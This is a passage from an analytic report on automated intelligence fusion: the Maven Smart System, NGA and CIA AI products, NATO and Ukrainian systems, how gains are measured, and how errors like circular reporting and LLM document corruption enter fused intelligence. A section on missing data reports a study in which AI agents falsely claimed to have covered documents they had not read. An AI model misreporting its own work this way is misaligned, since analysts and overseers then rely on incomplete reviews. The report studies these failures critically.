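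Finding patterns is a more ambitious use. Sean Batir, the former Maven technology chief at NGA, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time. For example, an analyst might ask which piers had tankers alongside only at night during the past month. If the language model writes a query and the database counts the results, a colleague can read the query and run it again. If the model goes through thousands of rows itself, it may skip or miscount some, and its answer includes no calculation to check.

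Even a correct count can mislead, because it counts detections, not ships. A port will seem less busy in the rainy season if the satellites detect fewer ships through cloud. The language model could describe this as a drop in naval activity, and the analyst would need to know how often the satellites had a clear view before accepting that description.

### Where a probability becomes a sentence

The numbers and source references in a fused record can disappear at several points before they reach a written report. The software gave the naval supply ship from the last section a probability of 67 percent, based on an image match and a radio report. The table shows what happens to that record in a hypothetical reporting system with poor safeguards.

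| Step | What it produces | What the next reader may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Fused record | "Supply ship, 67 percent", with links to both reports | The prior of 1 percent, if the record leaves it out |
| Database query | A list of every ship with a probability above 50 percent | The figure of 67 percent |
| Retrieval | A passage about the ship's movements | A warning, elsewhere in the file, that the radio match was weak |
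| Draft | "A naval supply ship is approaching the port" | Any sign of doubt |
| Later report | The same sentence, with the draft as its source | The image match and the radio report |

The database query is the easiest of these steps to overlook because it contains no misleading sentence, but it converts a probable identification into a definite one. Suppose the list has five ships, each with a 67 percent chance of being a supply ship, and the draft refers to "five supply ships". On average, only three or four of them would be. If the identifications are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.67 to the fifth power, or about 13.5 percent.

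A careful draft would call the ship a "likely" supply ship. On the scale that US intelligence agencies use, "likely" covers probabilities from 55 to 80 percent, so the reader knows that the identification is uncertain but not its exact probability. An editor or another language model may then remove the only sign of that uncertainty by cutting the word "likely" when shortening the text for a briefing.

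Some systems automatically attach the identifiers of the retrieved records to the answer. In others, the language model writes the reference as part of the text and may cite a document that does not support the sentence. Even an accurate reference may lead only to the fused record, but an analyst needs the two original reports and the prior to judge the claim.

### Machine-generated products and analysts' assistants

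NGA already sends out some intelligence that no person has worked on. Whitworth, then the agency's director, said in 2025 that these products reach the highest levels of the US government and that each has a border with the words "machine-generated GEOINT". He suggested that NGA was the first US intelligence agency to apply such a label routinely.

Breaking Defense reports that the label includes a matrix showing whether a machine analysed the image, distributed the product, or both. Software fills in the matrix from information in the product. NGA would not release a picture of the label or its full text, so outsiders cannot tell whether the label gives the model's error rate.

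Whitworth said that the label would help commanders and the president to "assess and possibly ask additional questions". It should help people who read the original product, but an all-source analyst who copies the finding into a longer report could easily omit the label, and the next reader would then have no reason to ask. Whitworth also said that a person may need to double-check the model in targeting, warning and the safety of navigation. He did not explain how NGA decides which products can go out without that check.

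The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) is building AI assistants into its analysts' software. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that these "coworkers" would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). He also expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. Ellis promised that the assistant "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but that is hard to reconcile with having it help draft key judgments. These are the main conclusions at the front of an assessment, and an analyst who starts from a machine's version already has a suggested answer.

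Ellis also disclosed that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as written "without human involvement", but Defense One's account of the speech does not support so strong a claim. The public accounts do not establish whether an officer checked the report before it went out, and a report that an officer has checked carries very different risks from one that nobody has read.

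Baker, of NGA, said in June 2026 that AI agents were already part of his work (Edwards, 2026, *Rear Adm. Michael Baker*). He hopes an agent will help train him as they work through a problem together. NGA requires new and existing staff to have skills in AI and data management.

The Pentagon also has GenAI.mil, a general-purpose service introduced in December 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). It offers Google's Gemini and has added tools from OpenAI and xAI, according to Stanley's remarks, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). The Pentagon is also moving GAMECHANGER, its tool for searching policy documents, onto the service.

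GenAI.mil is an office tool, not a fusion platform, but staff could use it in the last stage of fusion. An officer might paste several reports into a chatbot, ask for a summary and put the result in a briefing. The summary would lack the links to original records that a platform such as MSS can store, unless the officer added the references by hand.

### Who runs Maven, and how many people use it

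Responsibility for MSS has moved several times. From 2022 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) paid for its licences and managed its text functions, while NGA handled the geospatial work, including the computer-vision models. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to move oversight of MSS from NGA to the CDAO within 30 days. He also put the Army in charge of the contracts and told officials to make MSS a program of record by the end of September. A program of record is a formally approved programme with its own line in the defence budget.

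Feinberg asked for a plan that might later place MSS permanently in a new office for Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's project to link sensors, weapons and commanders across the armed forces. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for MSS and a related system, the Joint Fires Network. Palantir's contract has a ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, up from $480 million in 2024.

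In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The office's programmes continue under the new name. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's website now lists only two leaders. Pentagon spokespeople declined to confirm who directs the MSS programme. An unnamed source told Vincent that Colonel Molly Solsbury, whose appointment as director DefenseScoop reported in August, no longer holds the post. Vincent mentions the order to make MSS a program of record, but does not report whether the Pentagon met the September deadline.

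The move's effect on NGA Maven is also uncertain. Manson told DefenseScoop that, on her reading of the memo, nothing would change for NGA Maven in theory. NGA has a new director, Lieutenant General Michelle Bredenkamp, according to Defense Daily's *NGA Director Focused On AI Support for Mission, Transformation, And Workforce*. If NGA keeps building the vision models while another office runs the display, a user who finds a wrong label may have to involve both organisations to get it fixed.

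The number of users has grown quickly, although the published figures do not all measure the same thing. CSIS reports that MSS had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. That same month, Whitworth said NGA Maven had 20,000 active users, who reached it through more than 35 tools, so CSIS's figure may be for NGA Maven rather than MSS. CSIS then used Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months to estimate about 80,000 users for May 2026.

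James Mazol, a Pentagon official, said in September 2026 that the number of people using Maven had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). He linked the increase to the war with Iran. Every US combatant command was using the platform by March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

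Training has not kept up with this growth. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told DefenseScoop that there was no formal training on MSS because it was not yet a program of record. She also believes the platform spread so fast because it had so little structure, and worries that program-of-record status could stifle innovation.

### NATO, Ukraine and other countries

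NATO completed its purchase of a version of MSS in March 2025 and installed it one headquarters at a time. By March 2026 the system was running at NATO's supreme headquarters in Belgium and at a joint command in the Netherlands, according to *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System* (Rozouvan, 2026). Vice Admiral James Morley, the deputy commander at Norfolk, said NATO was still "at the foothills" of understanding what the system could do. He also urged care over how it takes in and gives out data.

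*Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that the NATO system reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026. This means it met the command's requirements and had security clearance for classified networks. Neither condition measures how often the system's fused picture is right. Colonel Arnel David, the officer in charge, said that NATO owns the system and keeps the data on its own servers. The system supports several AI models, including some from Meta and the French company Mistral, and NATO added more than 50 applications to it during 2025.

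David also said that the system follows two NATO standards, STANAG 4774 and 4778. The first sets a common format for confidentiality labels, and the second defines how to bind labels and other metadata to data. They are mainly used to control who may read what, but the same binding method could keep a record of origin attached to a report as it moves between countries.

Like MSS, Ukraine's Delta puts reports from drones, satellites, sensors and people on a shared map. It grew out of the needs of units at the front, whereas NATO installed its version of MSS in senior headquarters first. Delta began with Aerorozvidka, a group of volunteers who flew reconnaissance drones, and the Defence Ministry later took it over. The government approved it for use across the armed forces in February 2023.

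NATO stresses that its data stay in its own data centres, while Ukraine allowed Delta's cloud servers to operate abroad, out of reach of Russian missiles. Much of the public information about Delta comes from the Ukrainian government and the system's developers, and it covers what users can see on the map far better than how the software determines that two reports concern the same tank.

Much less is public about other countries. Semafor reports that Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, was using AI in 2024, but not what for. In 2025 the British government promised a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors and weapons by 2027, but this is still only a plan. In Israel, the best-known accounts of the targeting database Lavender come from unnamed intelligence officers, and the military disputes parts of them. What is publicly known about Chinese systems comes largely from military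 journals and procurement notices, which show what the armed forces want to build or buy but are weak evidence of what analysts actually use.

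## What automated fusion gains and how well the gains are measured

Automated fusion could let an agency watch more of the world, deliver results sooner, do the same work with fewer people, or reach correct conclusions more often. Coverage, speed, staffing and accuracy need separate measurements because one can improve while another gets worse. For example, a program that labelled every ship over 100 metres long a warship would be fast and cheap to run and would miss few large warships, but most of its labels would be wrong.

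The best public evidence that automated fusion increases coverage comes from scientists who track fishing fleets. Most of the evidence on speed and staffing comes from the US military, its contractors and researchers who interviewed them. There is much less public evidence on accuracy.

### Coverage: ships that do not broadcast

Many ships carry an automatic identification system (AIS) transponder, which broadcasts their identity and GPS position so that nearby ships can avoid them. Satellites can pick up these broadcasts, but the rules exempt many vessels, and crews can switch the transponder off. Radar satellites can detect ships whether or not they are broadcasting, but the images do not show which ones are. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) combined the two sources to count the ships missing from public tracking.

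The team, led from the non-profit Global Fishing Watch, processed about 753,000 radar images covering more than 15 percent of the ocean, including the waters where over three-quarters of industrial activity takes place. Software picked out unusually bright spots, and a neural network classified each as a real object or not and estimated its length. The team then matched these detections against 53 billion AIS positions.

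This is the same association problem as in the cargo vessel example. Ships rarely broadcast at the exact moment the image is taken, so the team used a year of past traffic to map where a ship of a given type and speed would probably be some minutes before or after a broadcast. The software scored each possible match between a ship and a radar detection by that probability, then adjusted the score for how well the ship's recorded length fitted the radar estimate and how likely the radar was to detect such a ship.

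Between 2017 and 2021 the radar detected vessels 23.1 million times. The team found that 72 to 76 percent of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking, compared with 21 to 30 percent of transport and energy vessels. In AIS data alone, Europe and Asia had appeared to have similar amounts of fishing, but on the combined map 70 percent of fishing vessel detections were in Asia.

Paolo and colleagues also measured their errors. To estimate how many ships the radar missed, they checked its detections against ships whose AIS broadcasts placed them in the image area within two minutes of its capture. The radar had found more than 95 percent of those over 50 metres long and around 80 percent of those between 25 and 50 metres, but far fewer small boats. False detections were harder to count because there is no record of where ships were absent. The team therefore examined remote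 waters with very little AIS traffic and treated every detection without a matching broadcast as a possible error, which put the false detection rate at no more than about 2 percent. The network that separated fishing vessels from others was right 90.5 percent of the time on test data.

The weakest point is the rule for accepting a match. The team estimated that the radar should have detected broadcasting ships 17 million times, then set the threshold to produce that many matches. If that estimate is wrong, the untracked share is wrong too. Untracked vessels are also not necessarily hiding. Many of the untracked transport ships were in Asian waters where satellites receive AIS poorly, so they may have been broadcasting.

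In an earlier, smaller study, *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022) compared AIS with 24 radar images of the Indian and Pacific Oceans. AIS placed 529 ships in those images, with a ship counted again each time it appeared. The radar detected 493, of which 391 matched an AIS broadcast and 102 did not. Together the two sources found 631 ships. AIS alone would have shown 84 percent of them, and radar alone 78 percent.

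The researchers also estimated how many ships both sources had missed. They knew from the broadcasting ships that the radar detected about 20 percent of 20-metre vessels and more than 90 percent of 60-metre ones. If it detects about half of all 35-metre vessels, each silent one it finds represents roughly two. The radar had found 88 silent vessels in the Indian Ocean images, and the researchers estimated that the total was 172, give or take 30. The method assumes that radar detects silent vessels as well as it detects broadcasting vessels of the same length. If more of the silent vessels have wooden or fibreglass hulls, which reflect radar less strongly than metal, the estimate is too low.

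### Speed: targets struck in Iran

The most quoted measure of speed comes from the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. CSIS reports that the Maven Smart System helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and says this was ten times what was possible before the system. CSIS does not explain how it arrived at the earlier rate.

The war's first day is a poor guide to how fast the software finds targets. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), drawing on the Washington Post, says that Maven generated "hundreds" of strike coordinates in those 24 hours. Many of the other targets presumably came from lists that planners had prepared earlier. By the war's 32nd day, the Trump administration claimed 11,000 targets, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. That averages about 340 a day,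 a third of the first day's rate. The number struck also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range.

Other claims about speed are harder to check. CSIS repeats one from Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, where an unnamed NGA official says language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Without knowing which steps the official timed, a reader can't tell whether the whole process speeds up or only the search through images.

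A count of targets struck also doesn't show whether each target was what the military believed it to be. A missile hit a school in Minab on the same day that the thousand targets were struck. If a headquarters misidentified 5 percent of its targets, it would make five mistakes a day at 100 targets a day and 50 at 1,000. Even if new software halved the error rate, the headquarters would make 25 mistakes a day at the faster pace.

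### Staffing: the Scarlet Dragon exercises

Scarlet Dragon is a series of exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps develops and tests MSS. According to the U.S. Department of War, it began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise and now takes place three times a year. Soldiers practise finding, checking and prioritising targets, starting with simulations and ending with live fire at practice targets.

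*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that about 20 people using MSS matched the performance of the US cell of more than 2,000 people that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. The brief does not define "performance" or give an error rate for either cell, because its subject was how the Army built the system and Probasco considered the system's details unsuitable for publication.

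The comparison also spans two decades in which satellites, communications and ordinary software improved, so MSS cannot account for the whole difference. The 2003 cell faced an enemy who was trying to hide, while the exercise used practice targets. The figure of 20 people covers only the targeting cell, and some of the work may have moved elsewhere, perhaps to the companies that helped develop MSS. There were at least 21 of these, and possibly as many as 70.

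Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, made a still larger claim in a television interview that Democracy Now! replayed. He said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 war had taken 50 to 100 people six months, whereas one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. By those figures, each person planned at least 1,300 times as many targets per week. Yet Sankar summed up the gain as making American troops "50 times more productive than the adversary", which compares them with the enemy rather than with the planners of 2003. His 2003 baseline is also at most a twentieth of the size of Probasco's. The two may be describing different jobs, planning strikes months ahead and reacting to urgent targets, but the difference shows how much a staffing ratio depends on who is counted.

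Drew Cukor estimated that his people once spent 97 percent of their time gathering data, but the gain this implies depends heavily on the exact figure. If software removed all of that gathering, the same staff could do 33 times as much analysis. If the true share was 60 percent, they could do only two and a half times as much. The estimate also covers only how analysts spent their time, so it can't show whether the extra analysis would be good.

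Probasco writes that Army leaders hope to go further and make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, each to choose or dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people divided these equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision and no time to check a colleague's work.

### Accuracy: a few figures for one step

Military Times, citing Defense Department data, reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 percent of the time. Accuracy depends heavily on what the objects are and how well they are hidden. In the same article, Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, says that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets at the front because the enemy camouflages them. The soldiers Probasco interviewed noticed that Maven's algorithms got worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve them.

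These figures cover only object recognition in images, which is one step in fusion. To measure the accuracy of fusion, testers would have to score the final identification.

The gains claimed for written analysis are mostly expected rather than measured. SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a joint project of American and Australian think tanks, argues that people who collate evidence by hand can easily miss a document that contradicts their main argument, and that a language model could draw on far more material. This is plausible, but more material makes an assessment more accurate only if the model selects the right passages and the analyst weighs them properly. The report is based on two workshops, published literature and conversations with experts. At the time, managers in both countries had banned generative AI or restricted it to narrow tasks such as summarising documents,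 so there was little experience to measure.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Supporters of Maven also say that better targeting protects civilians. Namir Shabibi examined that claim in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), an article for the Intercept and Airwars, a British group that records civilian casualties. He concluded that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

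The analysis uses Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in Somalia, where Maven's image-recognition models arrived in December 2017, according to Manson. It compares the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of the article, gives these figures, from which the last row follows by division:

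| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths and the higher toll per strike for about 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but only about nine strikes harmed civilians in the first period and a little over 30 in the second. If the underlying risk had not changed, chance alone would produce a difference that large between the two shares roughly one time in four.

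The rules for strikes changed too. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". The Intercept (2020) explained that this removed a requirement for near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The Nation's *Death From Above* adds that commanders could attack anyone they judged to be a member of the armed group al-Shabab, whereas previously the person also had to pose a threat to the United States. Fewer agencies had to vet each attack. Shabibi's article acknowledges the looser rules and also mentions that lower-ranking commanders began approving strikes and that the military made more use of private contractors.

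Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths from each one. The "before" period also includes about nine months under the new rules, so it does not reflect the old rules alone. Later strike counts suggest that policy mattered a great deal. Common Dreams quotes Dave DeCamp of Antiwar.com, who counted 63 US strikes in Somalia in 2019 but only 51 in President Biden's four years in office. Maven was spreading through the armed forces during those four years, so its availability alone does not explain how often the United States strikes.

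The military also keeps secret which strikes used Maven, as Shabibi notes in *Maven's dawn*, the version Airwars published, so some of the 153 later strikes may not have involved it. Individual cases, such as the 2019 strike near Barisha in Syria that followed a Maven detection, can show how the software contributed to harm, but not how often it does.

The comparison therefore cannot show that Maven caused the extra deaths. It cannot rule out a benefit either, because the looser rules might have hidden one. It also concerns Maven's early image-recognition models, not the platform the military uses today. Bot Mutiny relays a claim from Manson's book that those models detected fewer than 30 percent of objects in unfamiliar terrain, though Shabibi's article does not say that this applied in Somalia.

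A Palantir spokesperson replied that Maven's "superior technology" was critical to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Bot Mutiny's article reports no casualty figures from that reply and no response from the Pentagon. In 2020 a spokesman for US Africa Command, which runs American operations in Somalia, told The Intercept that the command was working with Airwars, assessing the group's allegations and reassessing several others.

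### What a fair test would compare

A fair test would give analysts the same cases with and without the system and score their answers against facts that investigators established later. Suppose an agency has files on 200 sites, and inspections have since confirmed that 40 held missile launchers and 160 did not. The organisers divide analysts at random into two groups. One works through half the sites with the older tools while the other uses the fusion platform, and then the groups swap tools and move on to the other half. Both start from the same raw reports. The results might look like this:

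| Invented results | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Time per site | 30 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Launchers found, out of 40 | 28 | 34 |
| Other sites wrongly called launchers, out of 160 | 4 | 16 |
| Share of "launcher" calls that are right | 88% | 68% |

Here the system is five times as fast and finds six more launchers, but nearly a third of the objects it labels as launchers are something else. An agency might accept that error rate when choosing where to point a satellite next, but not when choosing what to bomb.

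The facts used for scoring must come from outside the system. If reviewers assess a strike with the same drone video and the same labels that led to it, they may repeat the mistake. The test must also include sites that analysts dismissed. A record of strikes alone leaves out the targets that armed forces missed, and they have little reason to go back to places they decided not to strike.

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary, reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in the Iran war, which leaves few strikes without Maven for comparison. The Scarlet Dragon exercise would be a better place to test what Maven adds, because the organisers know what each practice target is and a second cell could work through the same exercise with the older tools. To study civilian harm, researchers would need to compare strikes made with and without Maven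 in the same area and under the same rules, and only the Pentagon has the records that show which strikes used Maven.

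## How errors enter a fused product and become hard to see

A test that scores only final identifications shows how often a system is wrong, but not where its mistakes come from. A mistake can start with an old record, a bad match, a wrong label, one report counted twice, a sentence a language model made up, a lie, or data nobody collected.

Some of the best-documented errors in fused intelligence predate today's AI. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies told their government that Iraq had biological weapons, and most of them judged that it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Both judgements were wrong. The president set up a commission to find out why, with access to all the documents the agencies had used. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the commission's 2005 report, traces several errors from the first intelligence report to the finished estimate.

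### Old records, wrong matches and wrong labels

A record can be accurate when it is entered and later become outdated. For example, a registry might still list a company as the owner of a ship it sold last month. Tracking software increases the variance of a ship's estimated position as time passes, but fields such as a ship's owner or a building's use have no variance. A ten-year-old entry in one of these fields looks as certain as one from yesterday unless the screen shows its date.

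A record can also go out of date when somebody discredits its source. In May 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) warned that an informant connected to an Iraqi exile group was a fabricator. But it did not recall his report, and by July analysts were using it again. The commission found that the report contributed to the October estimate and to Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN Security Council the following February.

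Models can also become less accurate as they age. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study for two British intelligence bodies, cites research in which machine-learning models got worse over time in 91 percent of cases, as new data diverged from their training data. A language model's built-in knowledge stops when its training ends. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), models without search tools correctly answered 0 to 6 percent of questions about later facts, while single models with direct access to such tools often answered 70 to 100 percent correctly.

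A wrong association joins accurate facts that do not belong together. The October 2002 estimate said that many of the staff at a planned magnet factory in Iraq had worked in the country's old programme to enrich uranium with centrifuges. They had in fact worked in a separate programme that used a different enrichment method. In a fusion system, a wrong link can cause further errors, because the software will attach later reports about one person or ship to the record of another.

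Misclassification puts the wrong label on a real object. Iraq tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which most US agencies identified as centrifuge parts. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. According to *Case Study*, analysts concentrated on whether the tubes could work in centrifuges and set aside evidence that they were better suited to rockets. An image classifier whose categories include missile launchers but not crane trucks can likewise give a crane truck a high score as a launcher.

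### Missing data read as absence

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a missile launcher is parked at a site. A satellite takes a clear picture that would reveal a launcher 80 percent of the time, and the software finds nothing. The probability falls to about 8 percent. If cloud had cut the chance of detection to 10 percent, the probability would have fallen only to 28 percent, and if the satellite had never passed over, it would have stayed at 30 percent. On a map that displays only detections, the site looks the same in all three cases.

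US analysts made this mistake about Iraq in November 1990. They judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s because they had not detected a coordinated programme to build one. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been much closer to having a weapon. By 2002 some of them were making the opposite mistake. A CIA memorandum argued that years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors showed that Iraq's mobile weapons factories were "well hidden". A failed search should make it at least slightly less likely that the factories exist, unless the searchers had no chance of finding them. The commission remarked that the analysts never seemed to consider that the searches had failed because there was nothing to find.

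AI agents can create the same problem by reading only some of the documents they are given and reporting on all of them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents collections of documents to review. One task was to write a one-page brief on the security of a billing service, whose 100 files contained planted flaws such as stored payment-card numbers. Two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Fable, produced 128 incomplete reviews between them and explicitly overclaimed their coverage in 87. The share was lower when the agents delegated some of the reading to subagents (24 of 43) than when they did not (63 of 85), but the agents chose when to delegate, so the difference may come from the tasks. If an agent's brief mentions no weapons shipments, the analyst needs to know which files the agent opened, because the shipments may be recorded in files it didn't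 read.

### Counting one report twice

When sources depend on each other, the conclusion can be wrong even if every report is accurate. In the supply ship example, 1 percent of ships of that size are supply ships, and an image match has a likelihood ratio of 20. By Bayes' rule, the match raises the probability to about 17 percent. If the same match then reaches the platform again through an allied headquarters and the software treats it as a new report, the software will overstate the probability.

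| Times the software counts the match | Odds | Displayed probability |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 20 to 99 | 17% |
| Twice | 400 to 99 | 80% |
| Three times | 8,000 to 99 | 99% |

Out of 10,000 ships, the classifier matches 60 of the 100 supply ships and 297 of the others. A second, independent classifier with the same error rates would match about 36 of those 60 supply ships but only about 9 of the 297 others, so a second match would be strong evidence. A copy of the first match arrives for all 357 ships, so it can't help tell them apart. The probability that a matched ship is a supply ship is still 17 percent, although the screen shows 99 percent.

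For positions, covariance intersection limits this damage. Engineers have worked on the problem since at least 1996, when J. K. Uhlmann published a paper on it that *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) cites. In one dimension, the rule for combining two estimates with variances P₁ and P₂ is

1 ÷ P = w ÷ P₁ + (1 − w) ÷ P₂,

where P is the combined variance and the software chooses a weight w between 0 and 1. Ordinary inverse-variance weighting uses the same formula but multiplies both terms by one. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the example of two estimates that each have a variance of 1. Ordinary fusion reduces the variance to 0.5, as if the second estimate were fresh evidence. Covariance intersection leaves it at 1 whatever the value of w, because the two weights always add up to one. A copy therefore adds no precision.

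Covariance intersection is conservative, so it loses some precision even when two sensors have different weaknesses. Suppose one sensor's error has a standard deviation of 1 km from east to west and 4 km from north to south, and the other sensor has the reverse. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives a standard deviation of about 1.4 km in both directions, while ordinary fusion would give just under 1 km if the errors were independent.

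Cros, Amblard and colleagues (2024), in *Split Covariance Intersection with Correlated Components for Distributed Estimation*, call this conservative fusion, meaning that it guarantees a bound on the error, so the software does not understate it. The estimates are pessimistic, according to *State Estimation* (2026), because the rule treats all the data as fully correlated. The same idea can be applied to identity by raising the two likelihood ratios to powers that add up to one. A copied image match then correctly stays at 17 percent. But the supply ship's image match and radio report, which were independent and together gave 67 percent, could never exceed 17 percent either. An agency that used the rule everywhere would lose much of the benefit of fusion. The guarantee also assumes that each source states its own error fairly, so the rule does not protect against a source who is lying.

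Source tracing addresses the problem more directly by giving each original observation an identifier that stays attached to every copy, translation and summary. Software or an analyst can then group the reports by origin and count each observation once. This fails if somebody retypes a report without the identifier, or if an allied service conceals where its information came from. It also misses sources that share an influence but not a report, as when two informants heard the same rumour or two classifiers were trained on the same mislabelled images.

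A model's output can also be fed back to it as evidence. Hughes and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a biased model influences what an agency collects, the new data share the bias, and the model then assigns higher confidence to its predictions. Suppose a model wrongly rates one port as the most likely place to find supply ships. The agency photographs that port more often, finds more apparent matches there, and uses them to retrain the model.

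### Curveball

Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi who presented himself as a chemical engineer and said that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile factories. German intelligence first noticed him at a refugee centre in 1999, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. The German service questioned him and passed the results to the DIA, but refused to give American officers direct access. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA sent out almost 100 reports based on what he said.

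The October 2002 estimate attributed its judgement about mobile factories to "multiple sensitive sources". Curveball had supplied roughly 97 of every 100 reports on the subject, and the three other sources had supplied one each. The DIA had already declared one of those three a fabricator, and another withdrew his story a year later. The commission also warned that frequent short articles in the president's daily briefing could look like confirmation even when they all had the same source.

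Other evidence that seemed to confirm Curveball's account also depended on it. In December 2002 a CIA official wrote in a memorandum that several foreign services had judged him credible. They were all assessing the same man's story, so their agreement was not separate evidence that it was true. After the invasion, coalition forces found two trailers, which the CIA described as probable weapons plants. Curveball looked at photographs of them and said that some components resembled those he had described. The trailers seemed to confirm the same account that had helped to identify them. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons, concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to produce hydrogen.

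The CIA memorandum also claimed that American contractors had replicated the design and found that it worked. The Federation of American Scientists reported that Milton Leitenberg, an arms control expert at the University of Maryland, investigated this claim and concluded that nobody had built a replica and that the "evidence" consisted of drawings. Even a working replica would have shown only that such a factory was possible.

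Some of Curveball's story may have changed as it was passed on. Five German intelligence officials told the Los Angeles Times that he never claimed to have produced germ weapons or seen anyone else do so (*How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*). The officials had an interest in shifting the blame to Washington, and their account is hard to reconcile with the commission's finding that he claimed to have witnessed an accident with biological agents that killed several co-workers.

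Circular reporting was therefore a serious problem long before AI, but it doesn't explain the whole failure. Analysts also set aside satellite images that showed a wall across the path Curveball said the trailers used. A perfect record of where each report came from would not have prevented that mistake.

### Text that a language model invents or distorts

A language model can damage a document while editing it. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how this damage builds up. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields, including accounting and crystallography, and asked for edits that a second instruction could reverse. In one task, the model split a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merged them back in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger. The researchers'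 software compared the meaning of the original and final versions, so changing 200 grams of butter to 800 in a recipe would lower the score a lot, but writing 0.2 kilograms would not lower it.

After 20 edits, the models had lost half the content on average by this measure. Three of the leading models at the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lost about 25 percent on average. About 80 percent of the damage came from a few large failures, each of which lowered the score by at least 10 points in a single round of editing and reversing. Nearly half of GPT-5.4's runs had no such failure, so a supervisor who checked two or three edited reports could easily find nothing wrong.

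Laban and colleagues also found that weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading models mostly left it in place but changed it. A reader may notice that a paragraph is missing, but an altered date or quantity leaves no gap. Several conditions made the losses worse:

- **Length:** GPT-5.4's final score was 91 percent for documents of about 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, but 60 percent for documents ten times as long.
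- **Unneeded files:** removing documents on the same topic that the edits did not require raised the final scores of four models by about 3 to 8 points.
- **Type of edit:** splitting, sorting and merging whole documents caused more trouble than local changes. Much of the work of combining intelligence reports is of the first kind.

A basic set of tools for reading files and running code lowered the scores of the four models tested by an average of 6 points.

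The 25 percent figure does not measure the error rate of an ordinary summary, because nobody checked the documents between edits and half of the edits were meant only to undo the others. On the other hand, the documents were much shorter than many intelligence files. Newer models may well do better than those tested, since OpenAI's scores rose from about 15 to 72 percent between two models released 16 months apart.

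Adding more agents does not reliably fix the problem. *Lost in Delegation* compared single models that did their own searching with setups in which one agent could hand the search to others. Allowing handovers lowered accuracy in 22 of 32 comparisons and raised it in 7. At each handover, an agent may leave out a condition or misread a result.

Models can also invent references. Deloitte Australia partly refunded the Australian government for a report that contained nonexistent references and fabricated quotations from a federal judge, according to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, which calls a made-up citation in intelligence work a failure of provenance. An analyst can catch a made-up citation by looking it up, but only if they do so before other reports repeat the claim.

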